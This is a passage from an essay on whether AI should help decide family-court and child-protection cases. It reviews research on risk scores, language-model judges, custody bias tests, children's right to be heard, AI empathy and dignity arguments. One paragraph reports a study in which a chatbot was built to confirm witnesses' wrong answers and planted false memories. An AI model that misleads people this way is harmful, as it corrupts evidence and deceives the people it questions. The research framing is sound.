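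Standard testing would not reveal the mistake. Developers hold back some past cases and check the predictions against what happened, but they can only do this for the children who stayed at home, for whom 5% is correct. The error could also be in the other direction. The records would look the same if social workers had been prejudiced against these families and the 60 children would have been as safe at home as the 40.

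One way around the gap is to predict something recorded for every child, such as whether a court later removed the child. But such a model forecasts what officials will do, including their mistakes. A better way is to compare families who happened to get strict or lenient investigators, as in the Michigan research on foster care. If the strict ones remove 25% of children and the lenient ones 15%, the comparison shows how the 10% whom only the strict investigators would remove fare on average at home and in care. It doesn't cover the 15% whom even the lenient investigators remove, who appear to be in the most danger. Researchers can also improve the labels. *Better Together? (2025)*, on a randomised trial of an algorithm in child protection, used outside data about children's health to measure harm.

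Like AI systems, judges learn from incomplete experience. A judge who removes a child from home never finds out how the child would have done there, and seldom hears much about how the child does afterwards. However, a judge can ask questions about the child's family, such as whether a grandmother is involved.

### Risk scores for young offenders

Youth crime seems better suited to prediction, because reoffending is a definite event that the police record, at least when they catch the offender. The standard tools are older than language models. In one of them, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY), a professional rates a young person on 24 risk factors and six protective factors, then forms an overall judgment.

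In 2019 Songül Tolan and colleagues compared SAVRY with machine-learning models on data from the youth justice system in Catalonia. They measured accuracy by pairing a young person who reoffended with one who did not, and counting how often the tool rated the first as higher risk. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. SAVRY scored 0.64 and the best models 0.71, so even the best models ranked more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly. But among young people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly labelled foreigners as high risk almost twice as often as Spanish nationals, whereas SAVRY's error rate was about the same for both groups.

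A 2021 follow-up by the same team found two causes: recorded reoffending differed between the groups, and the models used details correlated with nationality even when nationality was left out. Correcting for either cause did not guarantee fair results. A court choosing between the tools would again have to set weights, by deciding how many extra correct predictions justify wrongly suspecting more foreign teenagers.

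Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin pointed out in 2018 that youth raises a defendant's risk score, because young people reoffend more than older people. But the law also treats youth as a reason for less blame, because teenagers are more impulsive and their characters are still forming. Stevenson and Slobogin calculated that age accounted for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. A judge who sees only that a 19-year-old is "high risk" may take the label as a description of his character, when it mostly reflects his age.

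Later work suggests that judges noticed the conflict. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's criminal courts after the state introduced risk scores, and found that judges were still lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Some regulators have since restricted such predictions. Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazil's rules for courts prohibit using AI to predict reoffending from personality traits. The Catalan and COMPAS results concern statistical models from before 2020, so they don't show how accurate a current system would be. The conflict over age would remain even if a system predicted reoffending perfectly, because it still wouldn't measure blame.

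### Applying a rule

Unlike risk scores, language models can read a whole case and give a reasoned ruling. Most tests of them as judges have used legal problems far from family law. Distinguishing rules from standards helps show what those tests imply for children. A rule ties a result to particular facts, such as a law that nobody under ten can stand trial. A standard such as "best interests" sets a goal and leaves the decision-maker to weigh everything relevant to it.

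In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students given the same case responded much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, but none worked.

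Whether that makes GPT-4o better or worse depends on what judges are for. On one view, someone accused of war crimes should not go free for being likeable, so the model did better than the judges. Posner and Saran leaned the other way, in a passage that the American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton highlighted. They argued that judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and that a model that decides like a student is worse than a professional judge unless students make better judges. Sympathy is also harder to separate from evidence in custody cases, because a father's warmth is relevant to whether his daughter should live with him.

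Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested newer models on a drier question: which state's law a judge should apply to a car accident connected to two American states. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had already given the case to 61 federal judges. Some versions contained a rule (apply the law of the place where the accident happened) and others a standard (apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the case). GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges' rulings were inconsistent. The judges also sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

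That is an impressive result, and it refutes the claim that language models can't apply law reliably, but it doesn't show that they can apply the best interests standard. The researchers could count errors because they built a case with a legally correct answer, even in the versions with a standard. They also accepted that a judge who gave a different answer might have been using the discretion a standard allows. A dispute between two good parents has no legally correct answer to check a decision against.

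*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examines how people and AI models decide when a legal rule conflicts with fairness in the particular case. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced law and justice, while the models mostly followed whichever one they were told to apply and ignored the other. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

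In a family court, the Children Act tells the judge to put the child's welfare first, but also to respect the threshold for state intervention and to follow earlier decisions of higher courts. A decision-maker that could apply only one of these instructions at a time would either return children to dangerous homes on a technicality or remove them from mediocre ones.

Models may also understand legal concepts better than their rigidity suggests. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules (2025)* found signs of real conceptual competence when models judged whether somebody had broken a rule, which counts against the older view that machines miss relevant features they haven't met before. Results were poorer on the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. *Prompting from the bench (2025)* reports that models changed their answers when researchers reworded the question and gave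 wrong answers about a fifth of the time. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs (2026)* raises a more basic objection, that asking a model what a disputed word means assumes it has one correct meaning. English care law depends on such words. Parliament did not say exactly when harm becomes "significant", so a model that supplies a confident definition makes a choice that Parliament left to judges.

### Same case, different answers

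Consistency was one of the main attractions of software, so it matters whether a model gives the same answer twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested this with 500 federal appeals that three-judge American panels had decided two to one. They used another model to condense each case to about 665 words, with changed names and the best arguments for each side. Then they asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question, with randomness set to its minimum. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

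| Model | Unstable on | Agreed with the actual court in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% of questions | 52.9% of answers |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Random guessing would match the court's decision half the time. But these cases had divided experienced judges, so a low score doesn't show that the models reasoned badly. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently on different runs, as if w in the custody example had changed from 0.55 to 0.65. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme didn't ask the human judges the same question twenty times, so their study doesn't show that people are more consistent.

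A court could also reduce this kind of instability cheaply by running the model 20 times and taking the majority answer. Panels of judges are less noisy because of the same averaging, but the model does it at a tiny fraction of the price. If the answers split 11 to 9, the court could treat the case as close and send it to a human. Posner would want that, since he said in his lecture that for a close call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The models in the table date from 2024, and Katz and Zamir found that later ones varied far less than people did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not vary at all on the car accident.

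Differences between models are harder to remove. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of answers. Lawyers and economists have argued over this question for decades, so neither model is simply malfunctioning. A ministry that bought one of them for its courts would be choosing a side, perhaps without knowing it. If models differed this much on custody, the choice of supplier could decide where thousands of children live.

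AI models also show some of the biases that people bring to a case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support (2026)* tested two versions of ChatGPT 5 along with DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models tended more strongly than people to see victims as especially virtuous. They were slightly less prone to the halo effect, in which one good quality colours the judgment of everything else, and much less prone to it when that quality was an impressive credential. In a custody dispute between a cleaner and a surgeon, this could help the cleaner. Overall, the models were modestly less biased than people, but the study concluded that variation between models and between answers restricts their use in court for now.

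### Tests on custody and care

Three studies come closer to the decisions family courts make. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a realistic Czech divorce case and asked in what ratio the parents should divide their children's time. Czech judges have had to specify this ratio themselves since January 2026. The researchers added one problem at a time to one of the parents, such as depression, drug use or violence, and asked each version 20 times. Half of the versions called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other half called them Parent 1 and Parent 2. The models were GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, all of them either small or older than the best available.

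The published averages for GPT-5 nano appear to show the share of time given to the parent with the problem. For most problems, the parent's sex made little difference. A depressed Adam got 48% and a depressed Eve 49%, and with intravenous drug use they got 15% and 17%. But when the problem was violence against the other parent, Adam got 2% and Eve 22%. With neutral labels the order reversed, and the parent in Adam's position got 15% and the one in Eve's 5%. The names therefore seem to have mattered, but each average rests on at most 20 answers, and the answers about a violent Eve varied widely. When the parent had repeatedly hurt the children, Eve got 5.5% on average and Adam got nothing. Eve's average and its spread would result if one answer in twenty gave her the children full time, another gave her a tenth of the time, and the rest gave her none. If so, the full-time answer may have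 been a mistake in writing the ratio. Depending on the model, between 9% and 20% of answers contained no usable ratio.

Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't claim to have shown that gender caused the differences. They were also interested in parents who ask a chatbot what to expect, so they gave the models no legal sources or worked examples. A system built for courts would have both. But their method is a good way to test any such system before use, since changing only the parents' names should never change where a child lives.

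*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used a much larger set of real cases, 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts from 2007 to 2017 on where a child should live. French law lists relevant factors without ranking them. One program learned from the rulings of many judges, while others each learned from a single judge's rulings. On a measure where 100% is perfect, the general program scored 82.63% and the best single-judge program scored 92.85%, even though the general program had at least 20 times as many rulings to learn from. The single-judge programs did not work well on other judges' rulings.

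The 92.85% score doesn't show that a machine can decide custody, because it measures only agreement with the judge's ruling. A program that copied a judge who was always wrong would get a perfect score. Always answering "mother" would have matched 67% of the rulings. The programs also took the facts from the judgments themselves, and a judge who has decided for the mother tends to describe the facts in a way that supports her. The study does show that the outcome depends partly on who the judge is. A court that wanted to automate custody decisions from past rulings would therefore have to choose which judge to copy, or average all the judges and use a standard that none of them had applied.

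Both studies gave the software facts that somebody had already selected, but selecting the facts is much of the work in a care case. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services (2026)* reports on a project with a large Canadian child welfare agency, where caseworkers set goals for each family in a service plan and record daily events in case notes. Language models could help trace how themes developed over a case. They could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, particularly in complex cases, because that depended on professional judgment about what an event meant. A missed appointment, for example, may mean that a mother has relapsed or only that her bus was late. Newer models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, a judge with 2,600 pages to read can't safely rely on a model to choose which ones matter.

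## Being heard, and whether empathy needs a human

Parents and children have a right to be heard partly so that a court can check what others have written about them. If a case note records a missed appointment, for example, the court can ask the mother what happened. A common objection to AI adjudication is that software cannot really hear anyone. This objection combines three claims. The first is that a human judge finds out more and so makes a better decision. The second is that a human treats the child better, so she is less frightened, feels listened to and finds the outcome easier to accept. The third is that being heard by a person matters in itself, even if a machine would have learned just as much and the child would have felt just as well treated.

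The claim that humans find out more than software does could become false as software improves. If children preferred talking to a machine, that would be evidence against the claim that humans treat them better. Neither finding would settle whether being heard by a person matters in itself.

### How a child's views reach a judge

Most children in English family cases never meet the judge. In care proceedings, the children's guardian talks to the child, watches her with her parents and carers, and reports to the court. In a dispute between parents, the judge can order a welfare report, in which a Cafcass officer or social worker describes the child's wishes and anything else that affects where she should live. Guardians and report writers also recommend what they think is best for her, which may be the opposite of what she asked for.

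A judge may also meet the child in private. Guidelines from 2010 tell English judges that such a meeting is meant to help the child understand the case and to reassure her that the judge has understood her, not to gather evidence. In *Re KP* (2014), a judge spent more than an hour asking a thirteen-year-old girl 87 questions in a dispute over whether she should return to Malta, and the Court of Appeal held that the meeting had become evidence-gathering. German judges, by contrast, must usually hear the child in person, whatever her age, and form their own impression of her, partly to learn about the case.

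Many children have no say by any of these routes. Researchers for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory reported in 2024 that court data showed no formal participation by around half the children in disputes between parents.

### What the listener owes the child

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 12, The right of the child to be heard* (2009) says that under Article 12, adults should presume that a child can form views, rather than wait for her to prove it. Very young children express their views through play, drawing, body language and facial expressions, and adults have to respect these too. Such signs are hard to read. According to Hesford, the nurse who first examined B noticed that she became very distressed when her parents were near and undressing her. B may have been afraid of them, or her injuries may have hurt when anyone moved her.

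The Committee divides the hearing of a child into five steps. First, someone tells the child that she may speak but doesn't have to, and what effect her views could have. The conversation itself should be confidential and more like a talk than an examination, and nobody should interview her more often than necessary, because going over harmful events can traumatise her. The decision-maker then assesses how well this particular child understands what is at stake, since age alone doesn't show that, and later tells her the outcome and explains how her views counted. If nobody took her views seriously, she must be able to complain or appeal.

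Software can already help with the explaining at the beginning and end, as Cafcass's AI-drafted letters to children do. The conversation in between is a harder case. The Committee wrote that the child must be able to trust "the adult who is responsible for the hearing" to take her views seriously. Supporters of a right to a human judge can cite that phrase, although in 2009 there was no realistic alternative to an adult.

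The text also only partly supports their position, because the adult who listens does not have to be the judge. It can be a teacher, a social worker or a psychologist, as long as whoever speaks for the child passes on her views correctly and serves only her interests. The Committee recommends that the child be able to speak directly wherever possible, but a court in which a social worker listened and software decided could arguably still comply with much of General Comment No. 12. The fourth step would be the hardest to meet, because the decision-maker has to explain to the child how it considered her views.

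### Whether a human finds out more

Judge Hesford found it extremely useful to watch B's parents give evidence. Psychologists have good reason to doubt that part of this benefit is being able to tell from people's manner whether they are lying. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 people and found that participants told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adults do about as badly with children's lies. In 2018 Lord Justice Leggatt, then an English appeal judge, accepted that demeanour is a poor guide to honesty and warned judges against relying on it.

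A hearing also lets the judge ask questions, which probably matters more. B's father said that he went to attend to her and woke up on the floor with B beside him and no memory of what had happened in between. The parents suggested that he had caused the injuries by blacking out. The written file contained that account, but only someone who could question the parents could find out whether he had blacked out before, how he was holding her or what the mother heard. Software can ask follow-up questions too, so this is a reason to have a live exchange rather than a reason to have a human judge.

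Children might tell a machine things they would keep from an adult. In a 2022 study at Cambridge, a small humanoid robot asked 28 children aged 8 to 13 about their wellbeing. The robot's questions seemed to pick up problems better than questionnaires filled in by the children or their parents, and some children confided things they had not told anyone in person. But the study was small, and these children had no reason to fear that their answers would decide which parent they lived with.

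A badly designed interviewer can also damage the evidence. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then had some of them answer misleading questions from a chatbot that confirmed their wrong answers. These people formed more than three times as many false memories as those who were not questioned. The researchers had designed the chatbot to mislead. A careless police officer can do the same harm, which is why specialists who interview children learn to ask open questions. Nobody appears to have compared such a specialist with a well-designed AI interviewer in real children's cases, so it's unclear which would learn more.

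### What children want from judges

Judy Cashmore and Patrick Parkinson interviewed 47 Australian children whose parents had been in dispute over their care. Most thought children should be able to talk to the judge, partly so that they could reach the person deciding without someone else interpreting their words. Many of the children wanted a say but didn't want to choose between their parents. A judge who listens and then decides makes this possible by taking responsibility for a choice that would otherwise look like the child's.

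Harker told family judges and lawyers that children often report feeling outside the process while adults make decisions about them. She expects that children would ask for more human interaction in court, which is plausible but a guess. When her organisation asked families about remote hearings during the pandemic, parents complained of not feeling heard, though she noted that in-person hearings already had the same problem.

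The Australian children were not choosing between a human judge and software, so their answers can be read in two ways. A child who wanted to speak to the decision-maker might want to talk to the software if it decided her case, or she might have wanted a person all along and never thought to say so.

### Experiments with AI judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how fair Americans think an AI judge is, and whether a hearing before one makes it seem fairer. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of several short stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old who wants a refund for a camera, asks for bail, or faces sentencing for manslaughter. John always loses. The study varied at random whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision followed a flowchart that showed how much each factor had counted.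 The stories described both decision-makers as highly competent. At the algorithm's hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm assesses his credibility and emotions.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating.

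| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| John can trace how the decision came about | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The preference for a human is clear but modest. Based on the published margins of error, ratings in the second experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so replacing the human lowered the average by about a third of a standard deviation, and adding a hearing raised it by about a sixth.

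In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that held a hearing and made a traceable decision about as fair as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset the unfairness people see in an AI judge by giving it better procedures. But a human who used the same procedures would still have been rated roughly half a point fairer. B's parents had a five-day hearing, so better procedures could not have closed the gap in their case. The argument is stronger for the many children whom nobody asks at present, since software could offer each of them a conversation.

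Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that a hearing adds less when an algorithm holds it, though the gain was smaller for the algorithm in both experiments. A hearing added 0.47 points for a human and 0.13 for an algorithm in the first experiment, and 0.36 and 0.23 in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but a rough pooling of the two comes very close to the usual threshold. People seem to think a hearing before a machine is worth something, but perhaps less than one before a person.

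The researchers also tried to explain why people thought the human fairer. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly the decision-maker had considered the facts explained 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a good opportunity to speak explained only 2%. On these figures, people objected to the algorithm mostly because they expected worse decisions, so their objection might fade if it proved more accurate. But the calculation assumes that, apart from factors such as general trust in legal authorities, nothing else influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, and this can't be tested with the data. The low figure for speaking is unsurprising, because the stories gave John the same opportunity to speak to the human and the algorithm.

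*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) came closer to family law. Its two experiments had 1,822 participants and used a divorce that both partners agreed on. In the first, 608 American online workers with an average age of 38 imagined that the divorce was their own. Each read a simple version, one with technical complications such as a mortgage and an inheritance, or one with emotional complications such as the partner's mental health problems. Either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. Participants rated how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable they expected the judge to be, each from 1 to 9. The human averaged 6.64 and the algorithm 5.71.

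People trusted the algorithm less in the emotional version than in the simple one. Technical complications caused no such drop, which fits the idea that people doubt a machine's grasp of feelings more than its grasp of rules. The evidence for the drop is weak, since a difference that large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time even if emotional complications had no effect. Chen and colleagues also found no larger gap for manslaughter than for a camera. This only partly contradicts the idea, because a manslaughter sentence is serious but not intimate.

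Other studies give a mixed picture. Yalcin and colleagues report that a 2020 survey by Natali Helberger and colleagues found that people may see automated decision-makers as fairer than humans, and that Ayelet Sela found that people felt fairly treated by software that mediated a dispute but not by software that decided it. In 2025, Anna Fine, Emily Berthelot and Shawn Marsh reported that Americans saw judges who relied on AI in bail and sentencing as less legitimate than judges who relied on their own expertise. Harker refers to unnamed surveys in which the public strongly resists AI in emotionally complex areas of law.

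None of these studies appears to have included minors. Yalcin and colleagues recruited through a marketplace that accepts only adults, and participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments judged the case of an adult stranger. Both teams also collected their data before ChatGPT existed. Harker points out that today's ten-year-olds can barely remember a time before it. They might trust a chatbot more than their parents do, or know its faults better, and the experiments cannot show which.

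### Explaining a decision to B's parents

People in Chen and colleagues' experiments valued a decision they could follow, whoever made it. *Re B* shows how AI can help people follow a human judge's decision. B's parents both have learning difficulties and very poor working memory and would have struggled with the full judgment, so Hesford attached two simpler versions that Copilot had made from it. According to the Transparency Project, one of them uses emoji as well as bullet points. Campaigners welcomed her approach, according to Legal Futures' *Court simplifies ruling for parents with learning difficulties in AI first*.

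Much of the help came from people. Each parent had an intermediary, a specialist who helps someone with communication difficulties take part in a hearing, and the court followed agreed ground rules. The judge intended the AI versions partly to help the intermediaries talk the ruling through with the parents. A parent who misread a bullet point could therefore ask the intermediary about it. This was important because one of the bullet points made the judge's findings less clear.

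julia507 sees the case as a model because the AI helped to communicate a decision that a human being had already made and took full responsibility for. The same method could help courts with the feedback that General Comment No. 12 requires. An English judge rarely has time to write one version of a judgment for a six-year-old and another for her fourteen-year-old brother, and software can draft both in a minute. The case is no evidence about whether AI should decide, since the AI started work only after Judge Hesford had finished hers. It does weaken the idea that a court must choose between human judges and the clarity that software can offer.

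### Three parts of empathy

People who say that a family judge needs empathy may mean that the judge should recognise a child's feelings, share them, or act on them. Twelve-year-old Jon sat through more than 30 contact sessions with his back to his father. A judge who recognises Jon's feelings understands whether his silence comes from fear, anger or loyalty to his mother. A judge who shares them is also distressed. A judge who acts on them might end the sessions or find another way for Jon to see his father. Someone can do one of these without doing all three. A bully, for example, is often good at recognising fear, and a kind but clumsy relative may share a child's distress without doing anything useful about it.

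A court order depends on recognising what a person feels and responding to it. Software can do some of both, at least in the sense that it can identify a likely emotion from a description and recommend a response. There is no good evidence that it shares the feeling. Harker holds that AI cannot experience human emotions vicariously, but adds that it is remarkably good at faking empathy and that nobody can be sure when a human is faking it too.

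*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared written replies that doctors and ChatGPT gave on an online forum. People rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic, with an average of 3.25 against 2.60 for the doctors' replies, a medium-sized difference (standardised effect of 0.56). They also gave higher ratings to replies they believed a doctor had written, so the highest ratings went to ChatGPT replies that the researchers had presented as a doctor's.

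*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how believing that a reply comes from a human affects people's response to it. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received empathic replies. AI wrote all of the replies, but the researchers presented some as coming from a human. Participants rated the replies they thought were human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings dropped if they suspected that the human had used AI to help.

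The study separated understanding someone's feeling, feeling it with them, and caring about them. The label mattered mostly for replies that expressed shared feeling or care. This makes sense, because a description of someone's situation can be accurate whoever wrote it, but "I feel for you" is false if nobody feels anything. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants would even wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. This is relevant to family courts, where the usual argument for machines is that they would shorten the wait. But a baby in foster care who waits months for a decision loses time in which she could be forming bonds, which is much more harmful than waiting for a sympathetic message.

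Related research also finds that people respond separately to the quality of the words and to who wrote them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its main finding in its title. By contrast, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by humans and by AI when responses were accurately labeled, because the AI's better wording made up for the penalty of being labeled as AI.

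A court cannot tell a child that a judge has read her letter when software has read it, even if that would comfort her, so the relevant experimental condition for courts is the one with accurate labels. A court could honestly offer patient software that never gets tired or hungry, and the evidence suggests that many people would find this comforting. Whether humans treat children better therefore depends on the judge and the software. A rushed judge may well do worse than the software. A judge with time to sit down with the child offers care that the child can believe in, and these experiments suggest that people value this belief highly.

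### The objection that empathy plays favourites

Empathy may also make decisions less fair. The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that we feel it most easily for people who are attractive, nearby or like ourselves, which makes it a bad guide to what strangers deserve. In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, students heard an interview with Sheri, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up a waiting list for help, ahead of other children who had no interview. Among students who tried to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who tried to stay objective.

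A family judge faces the same temptation. One parent may cry at the right moment while the other, equally devoted, seems cold because he is nervous or speaks through an interpreter. A nine-year-old who draws pictures for the judge will probably win more sympathy than a fifteen-year-old who swears. Posner and Saran's comparison, in which sympathy for the defendant moved federal judges but not GPT-4o, suggests that training and experience don't remove the problem.

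The objection applies to sharing people's feelings, but it is weaker against recognising them. Adam Glynn and Maya Sen found in 2015 that American appeal judges with daughters ruled in favour of women's rights more often than judges who had only sons. The judges with daughters may have favoured people who reminded them of their families. Raising a daughter may also have taught them something true about how the world treats women. If so, the judges with only sons needed more empathy, and those with daughters didn't need less. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) makes the similar but more general point that some human traits that cause great problems in decisions also have great virtues.

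Courts can also make up for some of empathy's narrowness. Sheri did well because the students heard only from her. A judge hears both parents, and the guardian's job is to speak for the child who would otherwise be easy to overlook. Judges must then justify the result in law, so they can't give "she reminded me of my niece" as a reason, though it may still have influenced them. Software without feelings can also favour some people over others, as in the tests where language models tended even more than people to treat victims as virtuous. On balance, the objection supports keeping shared feeling under control, but it doesn't show that judges would do better if they couldn't imagine how a child feels. A decision-maker without that ability would have to get the same information some other way.

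### Being heard by someone

Suppose a ten-year-old girl tells her story over a screen to an AI that she believes is a human judge. It asks good questions and summarises her views perfectly, the decision is sound, and she goes home feeling understood. Years later she learns that the judge was an AI. Many people would think that she had lost something, even though the decision was right and she had felt fine. If they are correct, being heard by a person matters in itself.

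A sceptic will answer that her whole reaction came from being deceived. The test is then a girl who knew all along that she was talking to software. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that she would value the same words less, but they don't show whether she would be right to. People also pay more for a famous painter's work than for a perfect copy, and philosophers disagree about whether that is sensible or snobbish.

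People value being heard even when it changes nothing, which is one reason to take the preference seriously. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the decision, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to influence the target still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. Better decisions cannot explain that difference. Perhaps the students took the invitation to speak as a sign that the experimenter respected them, and it is doubtful whether an invitation from software could mean the same.

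The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues discuss, held that adjudication is special because it lets the affected person take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, a hearing before it is a sham. Language models at least appear to respond to reasons, because a different argument can produce a different ruling. Someone who still denies that a model can hear a child must think that hearing her also requires understanding what it would be like to be her and caring how things turn out. That requirement is coherent, but some human judges fail to meet it on a bad day, and nobody thinks their rulings are void.

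A person could hear the child even if software decided the case, because a guardian could listen and the software could rule on the guardian's report. But the listener plausibly also needs the power to act on what the child says. A child who tells an adult that she is afraid to go home is asking for help as well as giving information, and an adult who can only type her words into a system cannot promise that help. On this view, the person who hears the child should either decide the case or advise a person who must take that advice seriously. English guardians are advisers of this kind, because a judge weighs their advice and normally explains any departure from it. If a child is wronged whenever the decision-maker doesn't hear her in person, however, the present courts wrong most children too, since most never meet the judge.

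## The argument from dignity

The value of being heard can't fully explain why a machine's ruling would wrong a child who would never have met the judge. Many defenders of human judges appeal instead to dignity, the worth that a person has simply as a person, whatever she can or can't do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The state must respect people's dignity in how it decides about them, as well as in what it decides.
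2. For a decision as serious as where a child will live, respect requires the decision-maker to have a certain quality.
3. A machine doesn't have that quality.
4. So a state that lets a machine decide wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.

The way someone decides can wrong a person without making the outcome any worse. A surgeon who removes a patient's appendix without asking her wrongs her, even if she needed the operation and would have agreed to it. It is harder to say what quality the machine lacks. The quality must be something other than accuracy, because the argument assumes a correct decision. Human judges must actually have it, or the argument would condemn them too. In a children's case, the judge must owe it to the child as well as to the parents.

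### Treating people as objects

One answer is that a machine dehumanises the people it judges. In *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, Zou and Lefley (2025) interpret the Convention's guarantee of a fair trial in the light of human dignity, which they take to include protection from dehumanisation. An AI judge would threaten that protection, because people might go unheard and would face no human judgement or empathy. They conclude that this reading strongly suggests human judges should stay at the core of the process. Farooqui (2026), who argues for a procedural right to a human judge in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, says they hold that the Convention already includes such a right, but their own summary does not go that far.

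Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* cites a German example of the idea. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane, because shooting it down would treat people as objects and take away their rights. The state would have killed the passengers to save others on the ground. An AI family court is very different. If software sent B home because it had correctly predicted that she would do best there, the state would not be using her for anyone else's benefit.

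Dehumanisation must therefore mean something other than using people. If it means not being heard, or meeting no empathy, then this version of the argument repeats the case for hearings. If it means that no human made the decision, the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove. Huq distrusts the word "dignity" for a similar reason. He cites a survey that found five meanings of it in US Supreme Court opinions alone, and he thinks the word is useful only once a fuller moral theory has defined it.

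Children are at real risk of being treated as objects. Adults move them from one home to another, often without asking them, and a two-year-old can't complain to anyone. But a council and a human judge can treat a child this way too, so the argument from dignity needs a clearer account of what a human adds.

### Judges whom others can judge

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) gives a more precise account based on role-reversibility, the principle that anyone who judges others must be liable to be judged in turn, by the same process and with the same consequences. A juror who convicts someone of theft this year could be the defendant next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule, because citizens are judging one another. A program that sends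 people to prison can't go to prison itself, and they write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on people making better decisions than machines. In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that it gives a reason for humans to keep making some decisions even if machines become demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense.

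Children are a hard test for role-reversibility. The principle mainly requires that the judge could be in the position of the person being judged. If it also required that the person on trial could become the judge, every youth court would violate it, because a fourteen-year-old can't sit on the bench. Judge Hesford could in theory face care proceedings as a parent, under the same law as B's parents, so role-reversibility works as intended for those parents.

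The argument works less well for B. No court can take a judge into care or place a judge for adoption. A judge can remember being a child and imagine being born into a family like B's, but a juror faces a real risk of being judged in turn. The criminal jury, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, is also mostly absent from children's cases. English youth courts sit without juries, and the US Supreme Court held in 1971 that the Constitution gives young people no right to one in juvenile court. American "teen courts" come closest to role reversal. Teenagers there decide the penalties for each other's minor offences, and a defendant may later have to serve on the jury. Nobody would want eight-year-olds to decide whether another eight-year-old should go into foster care, so equal exposure to judgment can't be the main thing a court owes a child.

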